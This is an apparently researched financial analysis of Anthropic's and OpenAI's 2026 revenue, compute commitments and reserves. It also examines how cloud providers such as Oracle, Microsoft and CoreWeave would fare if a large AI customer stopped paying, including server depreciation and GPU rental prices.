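Anthropic's figures come mostly from its prospectus, but the quarterly ones are unaudited. OpenAI's come from press reports, many of which cite anonymous sources. *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI's annualised revenue was about the same at the end of November as two months earlier, and about 20% below the company's plan. OpenAI's $130 billion comes from one person familiar with its finances, who said only that it was on the balance sheet, so some of it may not be cash. Anthropic's $146.6 billion includes a credit line that it would have to repay.

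Anthropic's revenue rose from $41 million in 2023 to $386 million in 2024 and $4.6 billion in 2025, according to Parekh. It took in $16.28 billion in the first half of 2026, about 80% of it from businesses that pay by usage, and almost $17 billion in the third quarter. But its quarterly growth fell from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*).

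Anthropic's net losses were $80.7 billion for the first half and $23.3 billion for the third quarter, far larger than its operating losses. The net losses are a poor guide to whether it can pay its bills. Anthropic had raised money through notes that convert into shares. As its valuation rose, the notes became worth more, and the company had to record the increase as an expense even though it paid out no cash. Changes of this kind account for $72.4 billion of the first-half loss and $21.9 billion of the third-quarter loss.

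The third-quarter operating loss also includes a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' donations to charity. Without that charge and the cost of shares given to staff, Anthropic made a profit of about $2.5 billion, or 15% of revenue. That margin was 19% in the second quarter, before the company bought so much expensive short-term computing.

### Why the two annualised figures are hard to compare

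Anthropic calculates annualised revenue by multiplying the last 28 days of usage fees by 13 and adding twelve times its monthly subscription fees, according to *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped* (Ehsan, 2026). OpenAI also combines subscriptions with a projection from recent usage, according to *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026). However, OpenAI declined to explain its method to Forlini.

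A single good month can greatly change annualised revenue. Ehsan calculates that Anthropic's rose from about $71 billion to $81 billion during October. Even if revenue stayed at October's level through December, the fourth quarter would bring in about $20 billion, 19% more than the third. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) expects growth to pick up again in the fourth quarter, and October's figure supports that forecast so far.

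The companies also account differently for sales through cloud partners. Suppose a business buys $100 of AI services through a cloud provider's website, and the provider keeps $20. A developer that reports the sale gross records revenue of $100 and a cost of $20, while one that reports it net records revenue of $80. The developer receives $80 in both cases, but the gross method makes its revenue 25% higher. US accounting rules require the gross method if the developer controls the service before the customer receives it, and the net method if it acts as the provider's agent.

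Anthropic counts sales through cloud partners in its annualised revenue, but OpenAI does not, as Cape Fear Advisors explain. To allow for this, investors adjusted OpenAI's figure from $50 billion to $70 billion, almost the same as Anthropic's at the end of September. Without this adjustment, Anthropic appears about 40% larger. The $70 billion figure is more useful for comparing how much customers spend on each company's models, but the $50 billion figure is better for judging whether OpenAI can pay its bills, because OpenAI receives at most part of the other $20 billion.

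The choice also changes compute's share of revenue. If the $100 sale above requires $50 of computing, compute equals 50% of gross revenue but 62.5% of net revenue. Anthropic's compute share will therefore look lower than that of a developer that has the same costs but reports net revenue.

Anthropic's revenue under accounting rules turned out to be close to its annualised figure, although Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (2026) warned in June 2026 that the two might differ sharply. Four times third-quarter revenue is $67.8 billion, within 5% of the annualised $71 billion that Ehsan calculates for the end of the quarter, and growth during the quarter is enough to explain the gap.

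### Does Anthropic earn two dollars per dollar of compute?

Anthropic told investors in October that it earned more than two dollars of revenue for every dollar it spent on computing infrastructure. But Kahn reports that in the first half of the year it spent $2.4 billion on serving customers and $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research. With total costs of $12.1 billion, it earned only $1.35 of revenue per dollar spent.

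The $9.7 billion is probably Anthropic's whole research budget, including salaries and shares for researchers. It can't all have been for computing, because EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) puts the company's total compute cost for the half-year at $8.945 billion. If the entire $2.4 billion for serving customers was compute, at most $6.5 billion of the research budget was.

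Dividing revenue by the correct total gives $1.82 for the half-year, which is still less than two dollars. Anthropic's statement was true of the second quarter, the latest in its October prospectus:

| Quarter | Revenue | Compute cost | Revenue per dollar of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, 2025 | $0.4 billion | $0.9 billion | $0.40 |
| Fourth, 2025 | about $2.1 billion | about $3.1 billion | $0.67 |
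| First, 2026 | $4.7 billion | about $3.4 billion | about $1.40 |
| Second, 2026 | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | $2.08 |
| Third, 2026 | $17.0 billion | $9.9 billion | $1.72 |

The table combines figures from Parekh and from Tully's *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (2026) with first-quarter 2026 revenue from Fortune (2026). TMTPost's *Anthropic第三季度算力及基础设施支出达99亿美元，占营收58%* (2026) reports that Anthropic's compute spending rose from 48% of revenue to 58% in the third quarter. About half of that spending was for short-term computing. If Anthropic had paid a third less for it, compute would have been about 48% of revenue.

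Serving customers cost Anthropic only about 15% of its first-half revenue. Its existing business is therefore very profitable, and most of its computing goes into developing new models. If it rented computing by the month, it could cut its spending by doing less research, but under take-or-pay contracts it must pay for the capacity anyway.

### How much revenue do the bills require?

The revenue a developer needs depends on how much of each dollar it can afford to spend on compute:

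*required revenue* = *compute payments* ÷ *share of revenue spent on compute*

Anthropic's costs other than compute, excluding shares given to staff and the donation charge, were $4.6 billion in the third quarter, or 27% of revenue. On that basis, it would break even if it spent about 73% of revenue on compute. It spent 58% in the third quarter and made an adjusted profit of 15% of revenue. In the second quarter it spent 48%, and its adjusted profit was a larger share of revenue.

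The table shows the yearly revenue, in billions of dollars, needed at each of these shares. OpenAI's contract figure spreads the estimated $635 billion due by the end of 2030 evenly over five years, and is probably too high.

| Compute payments per year | 100% | 73% | 58% | 48% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, year to September 2027: 70.7 | 71 | 97 | 122 | 147 |
| Anthropic, October 2027 to 2030: about 117 | 117 | 161 | 202 | 244 |
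| OpenAI, known contracts, 2026 to 2030: up to 127 | 127 | 174 | 219 | 265 |
| OpenAI, its July plan, 2026 to 2030: 171 | 171 | 235 | 295 | 357 |

Anthropic's annualised third-quarter revenue of about $68 billion is slightly less than the $70.7 billion in computing bills due by September 2027. To cover those bills and its other costs, it needs revenue of about $97 billion for the year, or growth of about 15% a quarter. Keeping its third-quarter profit margin would take growth of 25% a quarter, and returning to the second quarter's share of revenue spent on computing would take 34%. Revenue grew by 47% in the third quarter, so all three rates are possible, but 34% would require fast growth for another full year.

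Anthropic's later computing bills are harder to cover. They average about $117 billion a year, so to keep the same margin it would need average annual revenue of $202 billion, three times its annualised third-quarter revenue. But the contracts would also give it much more computing to sell, since its annualised third-quarter compute spending was about $39 billion, a third of the later average.

### What if Anthropic stopped growing?

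With no growth, Anthropic would take in about $68 billion in the year to September 2027. After paying $70.7 billion under its contracts and $18.5 billion of other costs, it would be short by about $21 billion. It had $146.6 billion of cash, short-term investments and available credit in September and raised another $81 billion in November, for a total of about $228 billion before fees, which is enough to cover ten such shortfalls.

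These reserves also make a large difference to the later years. The next table assumes that revenue stays at $68 billion until September 2027 and then grows or shrinks steadily. It also assumes that other costs stay at 27% of revenue, and that Anthropic pays $451.6 billion under its contracts by the end of 2030 and signs no new ones. Amounts are in billions of dollars.

| Yearly growth from October 2027 | Total revenue to 2030 | Compute as a share of revenue | Reserves left at the end of 2030 |
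|---|---|---|---|
| −20% | 207 | 218% | 73 short |
| 0% | 288 | 157% | 14 short |
| 20% | 399 | 113% | 66 |
| 50% | 637 | 71% | 239 |

If Anthropic's revenue grew by about 4% a year, it could pay every contracted bill until the end of 2030, but it would have spent all its reserves by then. Paying the same bills from revenue alone would require growth of almost 50% a year. Anthropic can therefore follow Amodei's rule of planning around a low-growth scenario until 2030 only because investors have given it so much money.

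Even so, in the first two cases Anthropic would enter 2031 with no money and about $449 billion still to pay by 2045. Investors would probably have stopped lending to it long before 2031. But some of its contracts depend on conditions that suppliers may not meet, so its bills could be lower than the table assumes.

The table also leaves out computing that Anthropic expects to buy but hasn't firmly committed to. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) puts these estimated payments at $150–175 billion. If most of them fell due by 2030, they would more than use up the $66 billion left in the 20% case. Mowshowitz expects Anthropic to need more capacity than it has arranged, and a company growing at 50% a year almost certainly would.

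### What OpenAI's own forecasts imply

OpenAI has less revenue and a larger shortfall. Stan reports that in July 2026 the company forecast revenue of about $36 billion for the year and $350 billion for 2030, which requires growth of about 77% a year for four years. If growth is steady, revenue for the five years from 2026 comes to about $760 billion, compared with $856 billion of planned spending on compute and infrastructure. OpenAI would therefore spend about $1.13 on these for every dollar of revenue, even if everything went to plan. Partners that build for OpenAI may provide some of that money, so the company may not have to pay it all itself by 2030.

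OpenAI expected negative free cash flow of $278 billion over the five years, an improvement on the $305 billion it had forecast in May. It now expects to burn $45 billion in 2026, which leaves about $233 billion to cover over the next four years. If it can spend all of its $130 billion, OpenAI must raise about $100 billion more.

That calculation assumes OpenAI meets its revenue forecasts, and the company is already behind. If revenue stayed 20% below the steady-growth path from 2027 to 2030, OpenAI would take in about $145 billion less. It would then have to raise about $250 billion or spend less. It could spend less because its known contracts through 2030 account for at most $635 billion of the $856 billion, unless the rest includes obligations that outsiders don't know about. Cutting the remaining $221 billion would more than make up for the lost revenue, but it would leave OpenAI with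 less computing to train and run the models that are supposed to bring in revenue.

If OpenAI's revenue stayed at $50 billion a year, it could not cover its contracts this way. Four years of revenue plus the $130 billion comes to $330 billion, about half of what OpenAI may owe under its known contracts for 2026 to 2030, and some of that would have to go to staff pay. OpenAI would have to renegotiate with its suppliers or raise far more money than any private company has before.

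Investors are already more cautious. Forlini reports that OpenAI was struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round, even after reducing both the sum and the valuation it wanted. OpenAI plans to go public in 2027, which could raise much more, as it did for Anthropic. OpenAI's spokespeople say that annualised revenue from business customers doubled in the third quarter and that advertising is "scaling rapidly", but they gave no dollar amounts. Total revenue has been flat since September despite this growth, so either the growth has slowed or revenue from other customers has fallen.

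### Can customers leave, and will prices fall?

Sceptics have good reason to doubt that the developers' revenue is secure. At the end of June, Anthropic's customers had contracted to pay it only about $10.8 billion in future, according to Kahn. That is less than two months of revenue at the third-quarter rate, and about 15% of what Anthropic must pay for computing by September 2027. The company is trying to move businesses onto multi-year contracts with minimum payments by offering lower prices.

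So far, Anthropic's customers have mostly stayed and spent more. Rijo reports that its net revenue retention was about 900%, which means that customers from a year earlier now spend about nine times as much. The number spending at least $100,000 a year rose from about 950 to more than 11,900. The company has also become less dependent on its largest accounts. Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, reports that the five largest supplied about 25% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026 but 21% in the third quarter.

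These figures show that customers found the product useful during a year of rapid improvement, but not that they will stay if a rival's product becomes better or cheaper. OpenAI's revenue grew by 50% between the second and third quarters and then stopped growing. Landymore reports that people inside the company attribute the stall to customers not increasing their spending. The disappointing launch of GPT-6.2, OpenAI's newest model, was at least partly to blame. If one poor launch can stop growth within two months, annual forecasts for either company are very uncertain.

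Competition could also force prices down. In *Anthropic's quarterly revenue jumps to $17B, losses grow ahead of IPO*, Deutscher (2026) notes that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon beats Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on several tests, and that free open-source models compete with both. Parekh expects OpenAI to use the profit margins in Anthropic's prospectus to decide how far to undercut its prices. Google and Amazon could sell models cheaply for years because they have other profitable businesses, though as large shareholders in Anthropic they would also lose money by doing so.

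Price cuts have had a small effect so far. Anthropic told investors that lower prices on new models and contract discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. If customers had used the models just as much without these reductions, revenue would have grown by about 52% instead of 47%. Larger cuts would be far more serious because the computing bill is fixed. If prices fell by 25% and usage stayed the same, Anthropic's computing costs would rise from 58% to 77% of revenue, and its adjusted profit would become a loss. It would need a third more usage to recover the lost revenue. Anthropic has already paid for enough capacity to handle some extra usage, so lower prices might help it use data centres that would otherwise stand idle.

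### The $600 billion question

The best-known sceptical argument is *AI's $600B Question*, published in June 2024 by David Cahn, a partner at the venture-capital firm Sequoia. Cahn began with about $150 billion a year of Nvidia data-centre sales. He doubled it because chips are only about half the cost of a data centre, then doubled it again so that the companies renting computing from the data centres could make a 50% gross margin. By this calculation, AI would have to bring in $600 billion of revenue a year. Even after crediting the largest technology companies with generous amounts of AI revenue, Cahn found a shortfall of about $500 billion.

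For late 2026, the same calculation gives a required revenue of about $1.7 trillion, based on Nvidia's data-centre revenue of about $108 billion in its latest quarter, or $430 billion a year. OpenAI and Anthropic together have annualised revenue of about $131 billion, almost 8% of the requirement, up from less than 1% in mid-2024. Their revenue has grown faster than spending in percentage terms, but the gap in dollars has roughly tripled.

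Cahn's method exaggerates the problem while spending is growing quickly. It compares a year of chip purchases with that year's revenue, although the chips will work for several years and many have only just arrived. It also counts no revenue from the chips that Meta and Google use to improve their advertising and search businesses, unless someone adds an estimate. The calculation shows how far spending has run ahead of revenue, but a large gap doesn't mean that the revenue won't come, and revenue grew more than thirtyfold after Cahn wrote.

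Forecasters have repeatedly underestimated the developers' revenue. In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of predictions in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters, who have excellent records in forecasting competitions, had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion of annualised revenue by the end of 2026. By Todd's count, the two companies passed $100 billion in July. AI experts' forecasts were closer but also too low.

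Anthropic has also beaten some of its own forecasts. For the second quarter of 2026 it expected revenue of $10.9 billion and an operating profit of $559 million, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO, potentially beating OpenAI to Wall Street* (2026). It reported $11.6 billion and $974 million. Its annualised revenue grew about twentyfold in 15 months, from $4 billion in July 2025.

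But the contracts depend on the developers' own expectations rather than superforecasters', and Todd found that company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. OpenAI's 20% shortfall fits that pattern. A small miss matters more to a company with fixed bills than to a forecaster, because the company must still make up the difference. Todd also published before OpenAI's plateau became public.

Past growth is a weak guide to the next few years because the sums are now so large. If computing takes the same share of revenue as it did at Anthropic in the third quarter, OpenAI and Anthropic will need combined revenue of about $420–500 billion a year to cover their later computing bills, depending on whether OpenAI buys only what it has contracted for or everything it plans to. That is three to four times their present combined rate. Businesses worldwide spend well over a trillion dollars a year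 on software, so the developers would have to capture roughly a third of that or replace other spending, such as wages. Their customers could afford it if AI does a large share of office work, but the total is hard to reach if AI remains mainly a tool for programmers.

Anthropic will therefore probably have enough demand to pay its computing bills in 2027, but its ability to pay later bills depends on whether growth continues well beyond programming. It has warned investors that its growth could slow sharply. OpenAI could have trouble much sooner, because it needs both faster growth and new investors.

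### If the developers slowed down on purpose

A developer might also hold back new models for safety reasons. Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic's prospectus to mean that the company will slow frontier development only as part of an industry-wide effort. Anthropic also told investors that it could lose to rivals if it failed to automate its own AI research.

Slowing research would not reduce Anthropic's minimum payments to Google, Amazon or Microsoft. The company could give up some capacity at short notice, such as SpaceX's, but it would have to find another use for the rest. Research accounted for up to 73% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026, so halving it could free more than a third of its capacity. While computing is scarce, Anthropic could use that capacity to serve customers, and its revenue might rise for a time.

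That would work only as long as customers still wanted the existing models. If one developer slowed down alone, its customers could switch to a rival with a better model while it went on paying for idle chips. If every developer slowed down together, customers would have less reason to switch and prices might fall more slowly. But both companies signed contracts on the assumption that their revenue would grow substantially, and a long pause could leave them unable to pay. The computing bills therefore give each developer a strong financial reason not to slow down alone, and give both a reason to keep any joint pause short.

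## What would a cloud provider be left with if a large customer could not pay?

A cloud provider that lost its largest customer would keep its data centres and usually its chips, but it would still owe the rent and debts it took on to get them. It could rent the capacity to someone else, so its loss would depend mainly on the price a new customer would pay and how many useful years the chips had left. If OpenAI stopped paying, Oracle and CoreWeave could have trouble repaying their debts. Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet would earn less, but their other businesses bring in enough cash to keep them solvent.

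### What the provider loses and keeps

The largest loss is future revenue. A customer that goes bankrupt in the United States can ask the court to let it drop unwanted contracts. The provider can then claim damages, but it ranks alongside the other unsecured creditors and may recover only a small part of that claim. Any income from renting out the capacity again normally reduces the claim. US law also limits a landlord's claim for future rent to at most three years' worth, so SB Energy, OpenAI's landlord in Ohio, could claim only a fraction of the rent due under its 20-year lease.

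The provider usually keeps the chips, because the customer was only renting them. If the customer supplied its own chips, its creditors can take them, which leaves the provider with an empty data hall but no chips to pay for. The provider is safest when the customer has paid for the chips in advance. Oracle told investors in June 2026 that most of the growth in its backlog over the previous six months came from contracts with prepaid or customer-supplied chips. But OpenAI's $300 billion contract entered the backlog in the summer of 2025, so these protections probably cover little of it.

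The provider would still have to pay for its own leases, loans and equipment orders, often for much longer than the customer's contract would have lasted. In November 2025 Oracle had about $248 billion of leases that had not yet started, mostly for 15 to 19 years, while its OpenAI contract lasts five years. Even if OpenAI pays in full, Oracle will need new customers for those buildings in the 2030s.

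Some providers also own shares in the customer, as Microsoft does in OpenAI, and Amazon and Alphabet do in Anthropic. Writing down the shares would reduce the provider's reported profit but would not use any cash.

### Trouble short of default

A default is the most damaging outcome but not the most likely. As of early December 2026, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was publicly known to have missed a payment on a large computing contract.

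A customer in difficulty would probably first try to renegotiate, and might ask for a lower price, a smaller minimum commitment or more years to pay. The provider's best alternative is to find a new tenant, so how much it should concede depends on the market rent. If new tenants would pay only half the old price, the provider is better off accepting any cut smaller than half. The provider can therefore lose much of its expected revenue without either side breaking the contract.

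When capacity is delivered late, the provider or its suppliers are usually at fault. The customer can still pay, but it owes nothing for capacity it has not received, and it may be able to cancel, as Anthropic can with undelivered capacity from Microsoft. Meanwhile, the provider pays interest on chips that bring in no revenue. If the customer stays, the provider receives most of the delayed revenue later.

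New orders can also grow more slowly than the provider expected. Even if every existing customer pays in full, the provider has then ordered chips and leased buildings for customers it has not found. Alphabet is the most exposed to this. Its purchase commitments in September 2026 were $924 billion, almost four times the net value of its property and equipment at the end of 2025 ($246.6 billion, according to edgar.tools, 2026, a site that reproduces company accounts).

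### How long the companies expect servers to last

A data-centre building can serve several tenants in turn, but the servers inside, which cost more, may be obsolete before a second contract ends. If a customer leaves after three years, the provider can rent the servers out for another three years if they last six, but for only one more if they last four.

Each company makes its own estimate of server life, which determines its yearly depreciation:

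| Company | Life of servers | Latest known change |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | Generally six years | Raised from four in 2023 |
| Amazon | Five to six years | Cut from six to five for some servers in January 2025 |
| Microsoft | Six years | Raised from four in July 2022 |
| Meta | 5.5 years for most | Raised from five in January 2025 |
| Oracle | Six years | Raised from five in mid-2024 |
| CoreWeave | Six years | Raised in 2023 |

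On the same day, Amazon shortened its estimate of how long its servers would remain useful and Meta lengthened its own. Amazon said technology was developing faster, "particularly in the area of artificial intelligence and machine learning", according to Hudson Labs' *Amazon Server and Networking Equipment Useful Life Changes*. The shorter life raised Amazon's depreciation by $1.4 billion in 2025. Meta expected its change to cut depreciation by about $2.9 billion that year. The change added $2.59 billion to Meta's net income, or $1.00 a share, according to Hudson Labs' *Meta's Server Useful Life Went 4 to 5 to 5.5 Years*.

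The two companies may use their servers differently, so both estimates could be reasonable. But such estimates can go out of date quickly. Amazon raised its estimated server life from five years to six in January 2024, which cut that year's depreciation by $3.2 billion. Before the year ended, it decided to retire some equipment early, at a cost of about $920 million in the fourth quarter, according to CapEdge, another site that reproduces filings.

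Depreciation rose from 11% of AWS's sales in the first quarter of 2024 to 19% in the first quarter of 2026, according to Hudson Labs. AWS's operating margin stayed at just under 38% because its other costs fell as a share of sales. The shift towards depreciation leaves AWS more exposed to a loss of customers, since it can cut staff or electricity use when demand falls but can't cut the depreciation on servers it has bought.

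#### Microsoft's longer-lived buildings

In July 2026 Microsoft extended the estimated life of its data centres and offices from 15 years to 25, according to PYMNTS's *Microsoft Extends Data Center Lifespans to Soften AI Buildout Costs*. The change affects reported capex as well as depreciation. Under US accounting rules, a lease that covers most of a building's remaining life usually counts as a finance lease, and companies commonly take "most" to mean at least 75%. A 15-year lease covers all of a 15-year life but only 60% of a 25-year one, so it can now count as an operating lease, which Microsoft leaves out of capex.

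techstock01, in *Microsoft*, a newsletter analysis, calculates that this reclassification lowered the company's 2026 capex guidance from about $190 billion to $175 billion without changing what it planned to build. Microsoft had $329.1 billion of leases not yet commenced at the end of June. It will owe the same rent on them whichever way it classifies them.

### Burry's charge and the replies

Michael Burry, an investor famous for betting against American mortgages before the 2008 financial crisis, argued in November 2025 that cloud providers were exaggerating their profits by overestimating how long their servers last. He called the practice "one of the more common frauds of the modern era", according to The Wealth Advisor's *‘Big Short’ Investor Michael Burry Accuses AI Hyperscalers Of Artificially Boosting Earnings*. He estimated that the industry would understate depreciation by about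 $176 billion between 2026 and 2028, overstating Oracle's profit by about 27% and Meta's by about 21% by 2028.

Burry mainly argues that companies should not assume their equipment will last six years, because Nvidia releases new chips every two or three. If he is right about chip life, his estimate is now too low, because spending has grown so much since he made it. Suppose that 60% of the four largest companies' planned 2026 capex, or about $440 billion, goes on servers. Depreciating them over three years instead of six would add about $73 billion a year to depreciation expense. By the end of 2028, the added expense would total about $180 billion for the 2026 purchases alone.

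But a new chip doesn't make older ones useless. The electricity and cooling for an Nvidia H100, released in 2022, cost roughly 10 to 15 cents an hour. Its owner gains by renting it out at any price above that, unless a newer chip could make better use of the same space and power.

The strongest reply came from CoreWeave, which has signed a contract for Nvidia's A100 chips that runs into 2029, nine years after their release, according to Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit* (2026). Its chief executive, Mike Intrator, said that when a contract for a batch of H100s expired, CoreWeave immediately rented them out again at 95% of the original price. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said that A100s sold six years ago were still fully in use.

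Both companies have an interest in long chip lives, since CoreWeave borrows against its chips and Nvidia sells them. Full use also doesn't prove that old chips are profitable, because an owner can keep them in full use by cutting the price. CoreWeave's contract is better evidence because a customer has agreed to pay for several more years, though CoreWeave has not published the price or the number of chips.

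The evidence so far fits a six-year life for some Nvidia chips better than the two or three years Burry implies. But it comes from a period when chips were scarce, and Burry's charge would look much stronger if supply caught up with demand. Calling the estimates fraud goes too far, because the companies publish them and investors can recalculate the profits themselves.

### What older chips rent for

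Rental prices in 2026 rose steeply and then fell. An H100 rented for $3.28 an hour on 7 September, up 22% in a month, according to a Korean report that used data from the price-index company Ornn (정, 2026, *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*). At that price, an H100 in constant use would bring in about $28,700 a year, roughly what the chip cost new. The newer H200 rented for $4.56 an hour and the B200, from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, for $6.75.

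On 24 November the H200's rental price was $6.53, 43% higher than in September but 16% below its peak earlier in November. A Taiwanese report, 自由時報's *SpaceX傳大砍輝達Blackwell GPU租金 最高降35％、Anthropic不再續租5萬顆H200* (2026), gives these figures from Ornn and adds that the price of the B300, a Blackwell chip, had dropped 24% since mid-October. Prices for different chips can also move in opposite directions in the same week. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) reports that the B200 rose to $9.52 in the week to 28 November while the B300 fell to $10.85.

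Advertised prices can overstate what a provider receives. In mid-October, the H100 rented for $2.74 an hour in one index of completed deals, while the median advertised price was $3.53, 29% higher (EconoTimes, *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour*, 2026). A provider planning for the loss of a customer should use the transaction price.

#### SpaceX looks for a new tenant

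The closest real example of re-letting involves Anthropic and SpaceX. The research firm SemiAnalysis told clients in November that Anthropic would not renew its lease on about 50,000 H200s. It said SpaceX was offering them to new tenants from early 2027 at about $5 an hour, 23% below the market price. 自由時報 notes that neither company has confirmed this, and Anthropic's reasons are unknown.

What Anthropic originally paid for these chips is also unknown. It took over more than 220,000 Nvidia chips at SpaceX's Colossus 1 site under an agreement that initially cost $1.25 billion a month. If the whole fee was for those chips, it averaged about $7.80 per chip per hour, and SpaceX is asking roughly two-thirds of that. The comparison is loose because the site contains several types of chip and the agreement may have covered other capacity.

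SpaceX also cut its price for small groups of Blackwell chips from $15–15.50 an hour to $10–12. Parekh notes that this is close to what its largest customers already pay, so small renters may just have stopped paying extra for scarcity. Musk replied that prices were falling only for deployments of about 5,000 chips or fewer, and that some tightly connected clusters were getting more expensive (EconoTimes, *Musk Says SpaceX’s Average GPU Rental Price Rises*, 2026). If SemiAnalysis is right, the 50,000 H200s are an exception, perhaps because they are an older model. Musk has good reason to reassure investors, because SpaceX earns more than half its revenue by renting computing to Anthropic and Google (Udinmwen, *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google*, 2026).

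Anthropic was already the second user of Colossus 1. Musk's AI company xAI built the site in 2024 for its Grok models, and SpaceX acquired xAI in February 2026. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reports that SpaceX had trouble connecting the site to its other data centres, partly because the chips did not match. Anthropic could use the site anyway, but it rented it during a severe shortage of computing capacity, when a site with technical problems could still find a customer willing to pay billions of dollars a year.

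#### Prices when a large customer fails

If a developer failed, a provider would probably have to re-let its capacity at much lower prices. The 50,000 H200s draw less than 100 megawatts, while OpenAI uses whole campuses that draw more than a gigawatt each. If OpenAI left several campuses at once, its suppliers would compete for the same tenants. Demand for AI would probably also be weak, since that is the most likely reason for OpenAI to fail.

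Supply is also growing. Parekh cites a JPMorgan estimate that manufacturers will ship 23.3 million AI chips in 2027, up from 16.3 million in 2026 and 10.1 million in 2025. New US rules that stop Chinese companies from renting advanced chips in Southeast Asia may send some of that supply to American data centres. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes "a sudden overhang of supply" in late November. Prices had been rising until a few weeks earlier, so it is too soon to call this a lasting glut.

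Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on rented chips, might create some replacement demand. If OpenAI failed, some of its customers could switch to these models and run them on the chips OpenAI had rented. Ornn Data's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* (2026) argues that open-weight models keep older chips useful, and finds that the cheapest suitable one completes a task at about a fifth of the cost of a comparable closed model. But customers looking for savings that large are unlikely to pay enough to cover the rents OpenAI had agreed to.

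### A $50 billion site loses its customer

An invented example shows how chip life and the new rent work together. A provider spends $50 billion on a site, 65% of it on servers and 35% on buildings that last 20 years. With six-year servers, yearly depreciation is:

$32.5 billion ÷ 6 + $17.5 billion ÷ 20 = $6.3 billion

With four-year servers, it is $9.0 billion. If the provider assumes six years but the servers last only four, it overstates its profit by $2.7 billion a year at first and has to record the missing cost later.

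Suppose the customer agreed to pay $12 billion a year for six years, and the site costs $1.5 billion a year to run. The provider borrowed $40 billion at 7%, about what CoreWeave pays, and repays it in six annual instalments of $8.4 billion. The customer leaves after year three, and a new tenant moves in at once. When the customer leaves, the provider has collected $31.5 billion after running costs, so it still has $18.5 billion of its $50 billion to recover, before interest.

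The table shows the results in billions of dollars. The last two columns give the total collected, minus running costs, from opening until the servers wear out.

| New rent | Yearly cash after running costs | Yearly cash after loan payments | Total, six-year servers | Total, four-year servers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full: 12 | 10.5 | 2.1 | 63 | 42 |
| Half: 6 | 4.5 | −3.9 | 45 | 36 |
| Quarter: 3 | 1.5 | −6.9 | 36 | 33 |

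Two extra years of server life are worth $21 billion if the provider can rent the servers out at full price, but only $3 billion at a quarter of that price, because the rent then barely exceeds the running costs. Longer server life therefore helps a provider most when demand stays strong.

The provider would also still own the buildings, with a book value of $12.3 billion after six years or $14.0 billion after four. If it could sell them for that much, it would recover its $50 billion, before interest, unless a new tenant paid only a quarter of the original price. With a half-price tenant and four-year servers, it would break exactly even. But a buyer might pay much less for the buildings if the market had too many data centres.

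The loan becomes a problem much sooner. The provider still owes $22 billion when the customer leaves, and it needs $9.9 billion a year for running costs and loan instalments. If the new rent is more than about 18% below the old one, it won't cover these payments. If the rent halves, a provider with other profits could cover the $3.9 billion annual shortfall and keep the site, but one without them would have to renegotiate with its lenders or default. If the servers last only four years, the provider would still owe about $15 billion when they wore out.

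Finding a new tenant also takes time. The provider would lose $1 billion in rent, at the old price, for each month the site stood empty, so a six-month gap would cost it about as much as renting the site out at half price for a year.

The provider might also have to record a loss. Under US rules, a company must write down an asset if the cash it expects the asset to generate falls below the asset's value in the accounts. If the provider assumes its servers last six years, the site is on the books at $31.1 billion after three years. At half price, the provider can expect only about $25.8 billion, including the buildings' later value, so it must record a loss. If it had assumed four years, the book value would already be down to $23.0 billion, which is less than the expected cash. Optimistic estimates of chip life therefore make a later write-down larger.

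### Which providers could absorb the loss?

The next table shows the half-price and quarter-price cases for the real contracts, in billions of dollars a year. Both cases assume that all of a provider's developer customers stop paying and that the provider re-lets all the capacity they had rented. Most rows spread the published contract values evenly over the contract terms. Microsoft's row uses OpenAI's latest quarterly payments, and CoreWeave's uses an assumed average term of five years for its OpenAI contracts.

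| Provider | Developers' payments | Lost at half price | Lost at a quarter | Provider's yearly income, for scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 60 | 30 | 45 | 32 of operating cash flow |
| Microsoft | about 47 | 23 | 35 | about 143 of net income |
| Amazon | about 28 | 14 | 21 | 140 of operating cash flow |
| Alphabet | about 17 | 8 | 13 | 127 of operating cash flow in nine months |
| CoreWeave | up to 4.5 | 2.2 | 3.4 | about 10 of revenue |

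Oracle has the most to lose, though it doesn't depend on OpenAI yet. No customer supplied as much as 10% of its revenue in the year to May 2026, according to *ORACLE CORP*, Medici List's summary of its annual report. Only about 12% of its $638 billion backlog at that date was due within a year, but another 34% was due in the following two years. Oracle will have borrowed most of the money to build its data centres before the largest payments begin.

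Oracle is aiming for more than $30 billion of free cash flow in the year to May 2029. If that target includes $60 billion from OpenAI, renting the capacity to others at half price would wipe out almost all of that cash flow. Oracle could probably still pay its interest, but it would have little left to repay its $169 billion of debt. At a quarter of the original price, it would be about $15 billion short each year and would have to borrow more, with one of its credit ratings already a notch above junk. A long vacancy would have a similar effect.

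If OpenAI defaulted, Oracle could stop ordering chips for unfinished sites, and its database software would still earn money. Most of Oracle's AI capacity uses Nvidia chips, which nearly every AI company can use, so it could look for other customers. But if rents for that capacity also fell, Oracle could be at risk of insolvency.

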